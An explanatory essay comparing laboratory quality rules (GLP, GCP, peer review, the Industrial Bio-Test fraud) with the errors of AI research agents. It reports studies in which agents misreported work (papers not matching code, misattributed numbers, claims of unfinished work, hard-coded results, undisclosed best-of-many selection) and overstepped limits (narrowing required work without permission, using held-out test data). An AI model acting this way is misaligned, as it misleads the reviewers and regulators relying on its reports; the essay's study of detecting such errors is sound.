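# Scientific quality safeguards and the errors of AI research agents

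## How regulated science checks research, and what an AI research agent does

Regulated science is research that a company must submit to a government agency before it may sell a drug, a pesticide, a food additive or a similar product. The agency rarely repeats the work. It relies on a quality regime, which is a set of binding rules, roles, records and inspections meant to make the results reliable. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers safety tests that do not involve people, many of them on animals, and Good Clinical Practice (GCP) covers trials on patients and volunteers. Most academic research has looser checks. The best known is peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal publishes it.

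The people who wrote these rules had human researchers in mind. By 2026, AI research agents were also doing some research. These are language models with tools that plan studies, run code or experiments, and write up the results with little human help. A check that works well against a tired technician's errors may do little against an agent's, or it may work better, and this probably varies by safeguard.

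### One safety study under GLP

Two texts set the pattern for GLP. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted its Principles of GLP in 1981 and revised them in 1997, in *Council Decision Amending Annex II* (1998). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), which are Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FDA first issued them in 1978, after its inspectors found incompetent and sometimes fraudulent studies. The two texts differ in detail but cover much the same stages of a study.

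Suppose a company wants to sell a new drug and pays a contract laboratory to give it to rats for 13 weeks. Before the first dose, the laboratory's management appoints a study director, a scientist who is "the single point of study control" and answers for the whole study. The director approves a written study plan by signing and dating it. The plan states the study's purpose, the identity of the drug, the strain, number, weight and age of the rats, the doses, the type and frequency of measurements, the statistical methods, and the records the laboratory will keep. If the director later decides to change the plan, the director must write an amendment that gives the reason, then sign and date it. An accidental departure from the plan is called a deviation, and staff must describe and explain it in the records. An outsider can therefore compare what the laboratory planned with what it did.

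Standard operating procedures, rather than the plan, explain how to weigh a rat or calibrate a balance. Management approves them, and the laboratory keeps the current version in each work area and old versions in a historical file, so that an inspector can find out which procedure applied on a given day. The laboratory also keeps a record of each person's qualifications, training and job description. It establishes the identity and purity of every batch of the drug, and the FDA requires it to keep a reserve sample of each batch because this study lasts longer than four weeks.

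Once dosing starts, the study produces raw data: the original worksheets, notes, photographs and instrument output. The technician who weighs a rat writes the weight down directly and promptly, then dates and initials the entry. A correction must leave the old entry readable and give the reason, the date and the name of the person who made it. Computer systems must keep an equivalent audit trail. Under guidance on databases that the OECD added to its frequently asked questions in August 2026, the laboratory should also be able to trace processed data back to the raw data and reconstruct every processing step. Provenance is the general term for this recorded chain from a reported claim back to the run or observation that produced it.

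A quality assurance unit within the laboratory monitors this work, and its members take no part in the study. The OECD's *Advisory Document of the Working Party on Good Laboratory Practice* (2022) excludes any hierarchical link between the inspector and the person inspected. The unit first checks that the study plan contains what the rules require. It then inspects the critical phases, which are the procedures that must be carried out correctly for the study to be valid. If a laboratory repeats a procedure very often, the 2022 document allows the unit to inspect the process on a schedule instead of visiting every study. The experimental work of some studies may therefore get no individual inspection, though some national authorities do not allow this. At the end, the unit compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement listing what it inspected and when.

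The study director also signs the report, accepting responsibility for the validity of the data. The plan, raw data, specimens and report then go into an archive that only authorised staff may enter. The FDA's minimum retention period for a study that supports an approved drug is two years after approval or five years after submission, whichever is shorter.

Government inspectors provide an outside check. The FDA may inspect a laboratory at reasonable times and copy its records, and it will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses. The main part of an inspection is the study audit. RQA's *Inspection Conduct*, a guide from a professional association for research quality, defines this as a comparison of the raw data with the report. Inspectors mostly do not examine the contents of the internal quality unit's reports, and the OECD warns them against using those reports as an easy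 way to find faults. Visits are infrequent. BfR's *Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), a communication from the country's risk assessment institute, reports that Germany has carried out almost 2,000 inspections since August 1990 and now monitors 143 national facilities. That is about 55 inspections a year, or one per facility every two to three years at the current number of facilities.

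The FDA's heaviest penalty is to disqualify a laboratory. It may do so if it finds that the laboratory broke the rules, that this harmed the validity of its studies, and that lesser measures such as warnings have not made the laboratory comply or probably would not. The agency may then presume that any study from that laboratory is unacceptable, including studies done before the disqualification. A company that relied on one of these studies may have to show that the problem did not affect the study.

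GLP certifies that the laboratory did the work and recorded it as stated, but not that the science is right. TDR's *Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Handbook* (2001), from an international research programme on tropical diseases, leaves a study's design to separate testing guidelines and the judgement of its scientific value to the drug regulator. Under the European Union's *Directive 2004/9/EC* (2004), inspectors are likewise not to concern themselves with a study's design or with what its findings imply about risk. A laboratory could therefore follow every rule and still test too few rats to detect a rare tumour. The TDR handbook argues that compliance improves the science indirectly, since a written plan prevents false starts and approved procedures remove many systematic errors. That seems right, but a regulator still has to judge whether the study was worth doing that way.

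### Clinical trials and journals

The main text for trials in people is E6, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common rules. According to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, its third revision, R3, took effect in the European Union in July 2025, except for an annex on less traditional trial designs, which follows in January 2027. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) shares much with GLP, including a protocol, traceable records, named responsibilities and independent audits. It goes further on the science, since a trial must be scientifically sound and an ethics committee reviews it before it starts. It recommends a committee of at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medicine and one from outside the institution. The company running the trial should also register it publicly and post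 the results. R3 ties the amount of checking to risk, so the company weighs how likely each hazard is, how easily it could be detected and how much damage it would do. One tool is centralised monitoring, in which staff analyse the accumulating data from all the hospitals together. They look, for example, for outliers or for measurements that vary less than expected, which can be a sign that someone made them up.

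Journal peer review assesses scientific merit, which GLP does not. An editor decides whether a manuscript deserves attention, and if it does, a few outside experts consider whether the question matters, whether the methods suit it and whether the conclusions follow. These referees are usually unpaid and have a few hours for each paper. In most fields they see the manuscript and its supplements but seldom the notebooks or complete computer logs, so they mostly take on trust the records that a GLP quality unit would inspect. Review based only on the paper is called manuscript-only review. In artifact-aware review, the reviewer can also inspect the code, logs and data.

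### From a question to a paper

A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, for example to search the literature, open a file or run code, and feeds the output back to the model, which uses it to produce the next command. A typical project repeats this loop many times. The agent looks up earlier work, chooses a hypothesis, writes code to test it, runs the code, fixes any crashes, tabulates the results and drafts a paper about them.

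*Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues (2026), gives an AI research agent a recent paper from the computational or physical sciences, a task specification and a computing environment. The agent must think of a follow-up study, carry it out, and submit a new paper together with its full working directory. The paper is the write-up, the document that describes the work and states its conclusions. The rest of the directory consists of artifacts, which are whatever else the work leaves behind, such as raw data, code, logs, intermediate files and sometimes formal proofs.

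Other agents start with less guidance. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) is a coding agent with an instruction document and two "skills" (reusable sets of directions). People set the research area in a sentence or two and contribute nothing else to the research. The agent formulates its own question, does the study and revises the paper after review. AI reviewers that read only the finished papers rated them as favourable or borderline for a workshop, below the standard of a main conference track, and low on novelty. The workshop rating is rough because nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions.

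In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and hoped to have a more capable automated researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company defines the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (quoted in the Ammon News, 2026, reprint of that story). *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which presents independent case studies from July, also found its agents technically capable, able to do all the research engineering in two machine-learning projects. However, both resulting papers exceeded a conference's page limit, and its organisers would have rejected them unread.

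Results on reliability are worse. Kim and colleagues collected 135 submissions from nine agents, running on models that included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, reports that only 21 of the submissions passed the checks on research integrity and none passed every stage of the grading. The grading was strict, since failing one criterion meant failing that stage, and the judge was an AI model. Even so, running a study and reporting it accurately seem to be separate abilities. None of these papers was a safety study for a regulator, so neither GLP nor GCP applied, and how agents would perform in a GLP laboratory is largely a guess.

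### What a safeguard assumes about error

Every safeguard has an error model, a set of assumptions about who makes errors, how they make them, how often, how independently of one another, and what traces the errors leave. For example, the rule that a technician initials each entry depends on the assumptions that one identifiable person made the entry, that an inspector can question that person later, and that most people hesitate to sign something false. Designers of such rules seldom write these assumptions down, and they have little need to as long as the assumptions hold.

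The usual measure of how well a check works is its detection rate, the share of errors of a given kind that it catches. If a report contains 20 wrong numbers and the quality unit finds 15, its detection rate for wrong numbers is 75%. Each kind of error needs its own rate, because the same unit may catch almost no flawed study designs, which it has no duty to look for.

AI research agents strain these error models in at least three ways, most obviously through volume. If N reports contain an average of e errors each and a check has detection rate d, then N × e × (1 − d) errors get through. Ten times as many reports means ten times as many undetected errors if the detection rate stays the same, and it would probably fall if the number of reviewers did not grow. A quality unit has time to visit during a 13-week rat study, but an agent may finish a computational study before anyone has scheduled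 an inspection.

Agents also make correlated errors, which are errors that occur together more often than they would if each worker or reviewer erred independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 9% of errors get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spots, as many as 30% can get past both, in which case the second review adds nothing. GLP makes inspectors independent by keeping them out of the study and its line of command, but two copies of a model could meet that rule and still miss the same errors.

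Agents also write fluent reports that their work does not support. In 90 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, the paper did not match its own code, which a reviewer who sees only the manuscript has almost no way to detect. Agents' papers do not always look polished, however. One of the two in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' version had 15. But the agent in that study also supplied a single script to reproduce all its results, so a referee who judged the paper by its appearance would have marked down work that was unusually easy to check.

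## The human errors these checks were built to catch

The GLP rules were a response to a well-documented scandal, and comparing the two makes clear most of the rules' assumptions about error.

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States in the early 1970s. It carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, which Rosner and Markowitz put at 35 to 40% of all tests in the country's private laboratories in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (2023). (Both historians have served as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer.) In March 1977 the FDA's acting commissioner, Sherwin Gardner, told a hearing that the agency had assumed the evidence it received reflected "high quality professional science" (US Senate, *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977*, 1977).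 FDA staff were in effect doing manuscript-only review. They read the results and the written methods but, with rare exceptions, did not look at the work itself, so they had little chance of noticing a problem.

### A rat study at Industrial Bio-Test

The case began with a 22-month rat study of naproxen, an arthritis drug that Syntex sold as Naprosyn. The FDA approved the drug in March 1976, partly on the basis of this study, the only one that covered most of an animal's life. Around then, Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, was spot-checking reports in the agency's files. The Amicus Journal's *Faking it* (1983), an article that was published before the trial and draws heavily on grand jury testimony, quotes Gross as recalling that none of the rats had developed cancer. This looked suspicious because some ageing rats normally do.

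Inspectors went to IBT's laboratory in Northbrook in June 1976 and asked for the original records of the naproxen study. The study plan called for about 100 weekly weighings, but IBT could produce records of only 32. It had post-mortem records for only 30 of the 160 rats. Nobody could find laboratory records of the blood tests or eye examinations, and no chemist had checked how much naproxen was in the feed.

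The surviving records were in some ways worse than the missing ones. IBT's staff listed control rat 32 as dead on 21 April 1971, then recorded her weight eleven more times. Control rat 27 weighed 555 grams on 16 July, 370 grams on 27 July and 590 grams on 9 August, which suggests that technicians had lost track of which rat was in which cage. The average weight of the control males at eight weeks was 401 grams in the records but 321 grams in the report to the FDA.

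The agency later told Syntex that its scientists had seen serious deficiencies after half a day on site, although the full analysis took several weeks. Gross and a colleague, Manfred Hein, concluded that a reader of the report could not have detected the vast majority of the important findings. The report gave only group averages for body weight, with no range, so readers could not see that one rat had apparently lost a third of its weight in eleven days.

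Former employees explained how numbers had got into the reports. Philip Smith, a young technician who drafted the naproxen report, testified that he left the blood and urine tables blank because he could not find the final results, and that he refused to sign. The finished report had values in those tables and Smith's name on the signature page. He recognised the handwriting of two superiors, Paul Wright and James Plank, in the returned draft. Plank denied knowingly inserting anything false. In another deposition, quoted by Rosner and Markowitz, Smith said he had watched Wright make up missing body weights "out of his head" for a different set of studies.

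Much of this fabrication seems to have started as neglect. In one animal room, which staff called the Swamp, a faulty watering system soaked the cages, and 80% of the animals died during one two-year study. Technicians recorded many of them as "TBD/TDA", meaning the body was too badly decomposed and the technician had destroyed it. This left managers with too few animals and almost no post-mortem data. According to The Amicus Journal, Wright told a technician to replace dead rats with live ones from another room and not to record the switch.

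In 1983 a court convicted Wright, Plank and IBT's toxicology manager, Moreno Keplinger, of fraud. The FDA objected to naproxen because its application contained untrue statements, but never claimed that the drug was harmful. Syntex repeated the rat study and kept selling naproxen.

Other laboratories besides IBT were also under suspicion. The FDA began to doubt safety studies in 1975, and its inspectors visited 98 laboratories between 1976 and 1978. *The Principles of Good Laboratory Practice* (Cooper-Hannan, Harbell and colleagues, 1999) reports that they found some studies too poor for a regulator to rely on. The final FDA rules of December 1978 address the failings at IBT almost one by one.

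| What happened at IBT | The rule that answers it |
|---|---|
| Technicians confused the rats and recorded weights for dead ones | Animals in long studies must carry an individual mark, such as a tattoo or ear tag |
| Nobody measured the drug in the feed | The laboratory must test the mixture for uniformity and, periodically, for concentration |
| Entries generally lacked dates and initials | Whoever makes an entry must date and initial it |
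| Bodies decomposed before anyone examined them | Written procedures must cover animals that staff find dead or dying |
| Staff replaced dead rats and kept no record | The study director must ensure that staff document unforeseen events that may affect the study |
| Superiors filled in blank tables | The quality assurance unit must check that the final report reflects the raw data |
| Smith's name appeared without his agreement | The final report must include signed and dated reports from the individual scientists |
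| Original records went missing | A named person must keep the records in an archive with restricted access |

A manager could still evade all of these rules by forging initials, weights and feed analyses, but would have to make many entries agree with one another and would probably need several people to keep quiet.

### Seven assumptions about human error

The following list is a reconstruction from the rules and from the case that prompted them.

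1. Errors are occasional. A quality unit inspects only part of the work, which gives real assurance only if most of the rest is sound.
2. Workers err mostly independently. One person weighs the rats, another examines the tissue, and an inspector from outside the study checks both. Each has a fair chance of noticing a mistake by the others.
3. Work is slow enough to observe. Inspectors have to see a critical phase while it is happening, and a study director has to sign an amendment before staff act on it.
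4. Fraud costs effort and leaves traces. The rules on raw data, legible corrections, reserve samples and archives all make a false result more expensive, because the forger has to invent the records behind it too.
5. A person fears sanctions. Signatures deter only someone who would mind the consequences, which for a laboratory include disqualification and for an individual can include prison.
6. A person can be questioned and remembers. Initials, job descriptions and training records tell an inspector whom to ask about an odd entry, and the inspector expects that person to know something that is not on the page.
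7. Careful work and a careful report usually go together. The FDA relied on this almost completely before 1976. GLP relies on it much less, but journal referees still have little else to go on.

### How often people fabricate and make mistakes

The FDA's early inspections gave some support to the idea that serious errors happen only occasionally. By March 1977 the agency had reports on 12 laboratories from a pilot programme. Nine needed no action, and the other three had problems they could correct voluntarily. But Gross told the US Senate hearing that the number of bad laboratories was the wrong thing to count, because one large contractor could be responsible for far more studies than many small ones.

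Daniele Fanelli's *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), a meta-analysis of surveys, gives the best-known figure for research in general. Across the seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct in comparable terms, about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 4.5%. When surveys asked about colleagues, about 14% of respondents knew of someone who had falsified data. The 2% figure is probably too low, since some people will not confess even anonymously. The 14% figure is not a rate of fraud, because several respondents may have the same colleague in mind.

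Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in the Netherlands, using randomised response for the most sensitive questions. In this technique, chance decides whether a respondent answers truthfully or gives a set reply, so no single "yes" incriminates anyone. From 6,813 responses, they estimated that 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it. These estimates are also rough, because only about a fifth of those invited took part and careless answers can inflate a low rate in this kind of design. Half the respondents reported frequently engaging in at least one lesser questionable practice, such as saying too little about a study's flaws.

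Surveys depend on what people will admit, but some faults are visible in the published paper. Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2016) looked for inappropriate image duplication, in which one picture is used to represent two different experiments. Bik examined the figures in 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals by eye, and the other two checked each suspicious case. They found inappropriate duplication in 3.8% of the papers. At least half of these had features suggesting deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy. The true rate of misused images is presumably higher, because this method finds only duplicates that a person can spot within one paper.

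It is hard to tell fraud from carelessness by looking at a figure. Bik and colleagues (2018) followed up 59 papers with duplicated images in *Molecular and Cellular Biology* and concluded that most of the duplications were mistakes made in assembling the figures. The editors' enquiries led to 41 corrections and 5 retractions, with no action on the other 13.

Carelessness with numbers is much more common. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) measured it with statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually print the p-value beside the two numbers that determine it, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. If a paper reports a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees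 of freedom, the two-sided p-value should be about 0.036. Statcheck would flag "p = 0.03" as an inconsistency, because the correct figure rounds to 0.04, and "p = 0.06" as a gross inconsistency, because the error changes whether the result counts as significant.

The team ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight major psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. About half of the papers with results the program could read had at least one inconsistent p-value, and about one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Statcheck makes some mistakes, such as flagging p-values that were correctly adjusted for multiple comparisons, and many of the inconsistencies are trivial. Still, all of these papers had passed peer review, and a referee could have found the errors with a calculator.

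None of these figures is a simple human baseline for AI agents. The surveys counted people, while Bik and Nuijten counted papers, and each team looked for one kind of fault. The two-thirds mismatch rate between paper and code in *Into the Unknown* sounds far worse than 3.8%, but Bik was looking for something much narrower. The statcheck result, about half for humans, is perhaps a closer comparison, since it also concerns whether the parts of a paper agree with one another. I expect agents would look worse than careful humans in a fair comparison, but the gap would be smaller than if they were compared with error-free work.

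### Assumptions that were already weak

Errors at IBT were probably not independent, because technicians who would have made different mistakes on their own all worked in the same flooded room under the same managers. IBT also ran more than a third of private toxicology tests, so when a regulator compared two studies of similar chemicals, both might have come from IBT. Human errors also tend to be biased in one direction. Nuijten and colleagues found gross inconsistencies more often in results reported as significant than in those reported as non-significant, as one would expect if people recheck disappointing numbers but not welcome ones.

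Slow work is not much help in catching errors if nobody checks it. The naproxen study lasted almost two years, and the FDA did not see the raw data until nearly five years after the study ended. Syntex's director of toxicology visited once during the study and thought the cages could be cleaner, but did not examine any data.

Fraud took effort, but IBT was able to put it in. When Canadian regulators asked for the full list of mouse deaths behind two pesticide studies, Smith's superior told him to treat an invented summary table as "gospel" and make the details fit. Smith testified that this took at least 60% of his time for four or five months. The Canadians accepted the result. Enough evidence survived to convict three people, but The Amicus Journal reports that IBT had also begun shredding data, and an archive does little to expose fraud by whoever controls it. Organised fraud can also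 spread the work of faking over many papers.

The naproxen report is a good example of how much a report can improve without any improvement in the work behind it. Robert Hill, a toxicologist at Syntex, returned the first version in November 1971 with its errors and omissions marked in red, and warned that regulators would reject it. IBT sent a corrected version the following March, which satisfied Hill and went to the FDA. Hill later told the FDA that he thought IBT had only rewritten the report, without doing more laboratory work.

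Witnesses were useful, and without Smith's testimony it would have been much harder to learn who filled in the blanks. But witnesses' memories were patchy. Hill clearly remembered an FDA official advising him to submit the report and let the agency judge it, but neither of them seems to have written down the conversation, and Hill had not kept a copy of the first version. Gross's memory of a study without any cancer may also be slightly oversimplified, since the inspectors' 1976 summary includes criticism of inconsistencies between two tables of tumours.

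Sanctions were slow and uncertain. The convictions came about twelve years after the first naproxen report. By then Wright had returned to his former employer, Monsanto, which had promoted him in 1977, given him merit raises that year and in 1978 and 1980, and spent $1.4 million on his defence, according to Rosner and Markowitz.

Fear could also lead employees to go along with the fraud. Donovan Gordon, IBT's pathologist, found that an antibacterial chemical used in deodorant soaps damaged rats' testicles. The laboratory's president, Joseph Calandra, replaced the finding with a statement that the tissue was too decomposed to evaluate meaningfully, and told Gordon to sign. Gordon signed, and later explained to the grand jury that he "did not want to leave IBT at the time".

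## What goes wrong in research done by AI agents

*Into the Unknown* provides the most detailed evidence on agents' errors, because it published each submission's code, logs and result files along with its paper. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied fifteen open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Each problem extends one of the scientist's own papers in a direction the scientist believed nobody had published on. The scientist also set the conditions for success, which the agents received in full before starting. The agents had no time limit. If an agent stopped, a program restarted it until it judged its own work complete, for up to five rounds.

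### What the integrity check found

GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, graded each submission four times against a list of integrity criteria for that problem. One criterion is that the numbers in the paper trace to entries in the logs. A submission passed only if it met every criterion in at least three of the four gradings. All 21 passes came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra itself passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents had no passes and would still have had none with a pass mark of 90% of the criteria, so strict grading does not explain their failures.

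Ninety papers did not match their own code, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. One submission can count in several categories. Blatant cheating was rare, and only two submissions had hard-coded results, meaning numbers the agent typed into a program and presented as computed.

Weak self-checking helps explain the false claims. The researchers read the full records of 64 runs, and in 58 of them the agent accepted a limited check, or a result that other evidence contradicted, as good enough. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it could not detect the omission.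 The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

In 21 of the 64 runs, the agent also replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower aim, without permission. A human scientist might reasonably make such changes, but under GLP the study director would have to sign an amendment first. Record-keeping failures were more common. In 128 of the 135 submissions, records required by the instructions were missing or inadequate, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation or a training log for each run.

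### Real numbers in the wrong place

A failed integrity check does not show what kind of error the agent made. Fabrication means reporting a result that was never produced. Misattribution means reporting a number the agent produced for one experiment, metric or run as if it came from another. In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the benchmark's published files to find out which error is more common.

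The analysis began with the judge's verdicts on 2,376 integrity criteria. Submissions often failed the criteria that compare the write-up with the work. They failed 52% of those on whether the paper matches the code and 38% of those on whether numbers are traceable, but only about 1% of the criteria on hard-coded results or on borrowing outside code. In typical failures, an agent claimed 400 passes through the training data when its logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when it had run nine.

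The team then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand, comparing each number with the agent's result files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, and 158 were traceable to the right source. The other 53 were unsupported. Of those, 47 were misattributed, meaning they existed in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 did not appear in the files as results. The sample deliberately included many claims that were easy to trace. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

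Suppose an agent compares a new method of predicting melting points with an older one. It trains the new method five times from different random starting points, or seeds, and gets errors of 0.182, 0.190, 0.205, 0.233 and 0.260, which average 0.214. The older method's average error is 0.229. The agent then writes in its paper that the new method has a mean error of 0.182 over five seeds, but 0.182 is the error from the first seed alone. As a result, the paper reports an improvement of about 21% when the true improvement is about 7%.

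A referee would see nothing odd in this paper. Programs such as statcheck would not flag it either, because its numbers agree with one another. An inspector who searched the raw data for 0.182 would find it and might stop checking.

The real cases were similar. One agent reported the unmodified baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another reported a standard deviation as its method's error. A third reported an overhead "multiplier" of 1.57, but that value appeared in its files only as a time of 1.57 seconds.

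Some of the six numbers with no source were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved, so these were not clearly fabricated either. Staff at IBT had to invent data to fill a blank table, but an agent can fill one with the wrong values from its own files, which may contain thousands of plausible ones.

There are reasons for caution about the four-in-five figure. Both labellers belonged to the research team, although they agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled. When one of them relabelled 20 old claims without seeing the first labels, 5 changed, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels may understate misattribution. More importantly, the sample contained only numbers with a decimal point, a percentage sign or an exponent, so it could not include a false claim to have run ten seeds. The finding therefore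 applies only to reported results and does not rule out that agents quite often describe procedures they never carried out.

Misattribution is not always an honest mistake. In InnovationEval, a 2026 study, agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs and disclosed this only in passing or not at all.

### Tracing a number to its source

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for each number in the paper, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two labelled samples. *Beyond fabrication* proposes a stricter claim-to-evidence checker, a program that also tests whether the number belongs to the result the sentence describes. It uses no language model and always gives the same answer for the same files.

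The checker takes each number from the paper together with its context, either the surrounding 160 characters or the labels of its table row and column and the caption. It then looks for entries in the machine-written result files that round to the same value. It ignores the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since a number in the agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced it. For each match, it compares the words around the claim, C, with the words that label the entry, E:

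score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The numerator counts the words the two share, and the denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that overlap with almost everything. In the melting-point example, suppose the claim's words are "new", "method", "mean", "error", "five" and "seeds", and the label of the first run's result is "new", "method", "seed", "1" and "error". They share three of eight distinct words, so the score is 3/√(8 × 6), or about 0.43. The checker requires at least 0.12, so the misattributed number easily passes this stage.

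In the second stage, the checker changes the last digits of the claim to create ten decoys, here 0.172, 0.174 and so on up to 0.192, and scores each in the same way. It certifies the claim only if the real value outscores every decoy. One decoy, 0.190, equals the result of the second seed, and that entry's label shares the same three words with the claim. The scores tie, so the checker does not certify the claim, which is correct but lucky. If the second seed's error had been 0.191, no decoy would have matched it, and the checker would have certified a misattributed number.

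The checker occasionally certifies claims that it should not. It certified 85 of the 211 genuine claims in the labelled samples, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92%. The word comparison was the main safeguard against misattribution. The decoys mainly guard against values that do not belong in the files at all, and they reduced the share of deliberately false test values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

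The trade-off is low coverage, as the checker certified only 23% of all claims in the submissions that the team had set aside for the final test. At that rate, it would certify about 23 of the 100 numerical results in a paper, and about 22 of those would be right. Human labellers would find a correct source for roughly 44 of the other 77, so an auditor who rejected every number marked "not verified" would be wrong more often than right. The checker can miss a true claim when, for example, a sentence with many numbers dilutes the word overlap or a log line with an unhelpful label outscores the correct entry.

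The team also gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's 7. On claims not used for tuning, the two were right in 51 of the 52 cases where both accepted a claim. It seems sensible to let the checker certify what it can and have the model sort the rest for human review.

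### Flawed choices before the write-up

A reported number can mislead even when it comes from the run the paper names, if the agent designed or selected that run badly. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four failures of this kind. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no model could have seen it in training.

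*Inappropriate benchmark selection* means choosing test datasets that make a method look good. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 each had to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. When Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it could not.

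*Data leakage* means letting the test data influence the training. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest leakage. Neither system showed leakage. But in 5 of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Its papers sometimes didn't disclose that it had changed the data.

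*Metric misuse* means reporting whichever measure of success makes the results look best. The researchers found no sign of this, although Agent Laboratory's choice between two equally good measures depended on which one came first in the instructions.

*Post-hoc selection bias* means trying many versions and reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data. Test data are meant only for the final measurement, and validation data are for choosing between versions. To look for this bias, the researchers gave each system's selection step five candidate studies, then reversed the order of their test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

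Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date. The selection problem may persist even with better models, because it arises partly from the surrounding program, which passes test scores to the step that picks the winner. In *Into the Unknown*, 23 of the 135 submissions still used held-out test data during development, including one from GPT-6 Astra.

### How much the records help a reviewer

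Luo and colleagues also tested how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. It caught 78% of the flawed projects, up from 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, down from 44%.

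This is good evidence for artifact-aware review, but the auditor was still far from reliable. Where natural examples were scarce, the researchers inserted flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, and these flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones. False alarms would also matter more in practice, where perhaps fewer than half of all projects have a given flaw. If 10 projects in 100 had it, the same auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 27 of the other 90.

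*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of every action. People can question those records using an "audit agent". The researchers inserted errors and asked people to find them. Participants with the audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of those who had only the paper and code. Because the first group had both fuller records and an AI assistant, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The audit agents also exposed a real problem, in which the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

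Research by AI agents can't be checked reliably if the records are incomplete. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 repositories of code and results that research agents had produced, and could not reliably audit 92 of them. In 79 cases a dataset or trained model was unavailable, in 10 the source code was missing, and in 3 there was no report. They classed these repositories as unverifiable instead of inconsistent, because missing records don't show that the results are wrong. A regulator can be stricter and refuse a study whose records are missing without proving that anything was wrong with it.

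Checking even a complete repository requires both running the code and reading it. Shen and colleagues point out that running the code can reproduce a reported number even though the code does not carry out the method in the paper. For instance, a program may contain the new component the paper promises but never call it. Reading the code would reveal this, but would not show whether the code produces the reported results.

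### Agents that dropped their attractive claims

Two case studies from July 2026 found something different from the earlier evidence, which might suggest that agents will report whatever sounds impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked each paper's human authors to grade the agent's attempt. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

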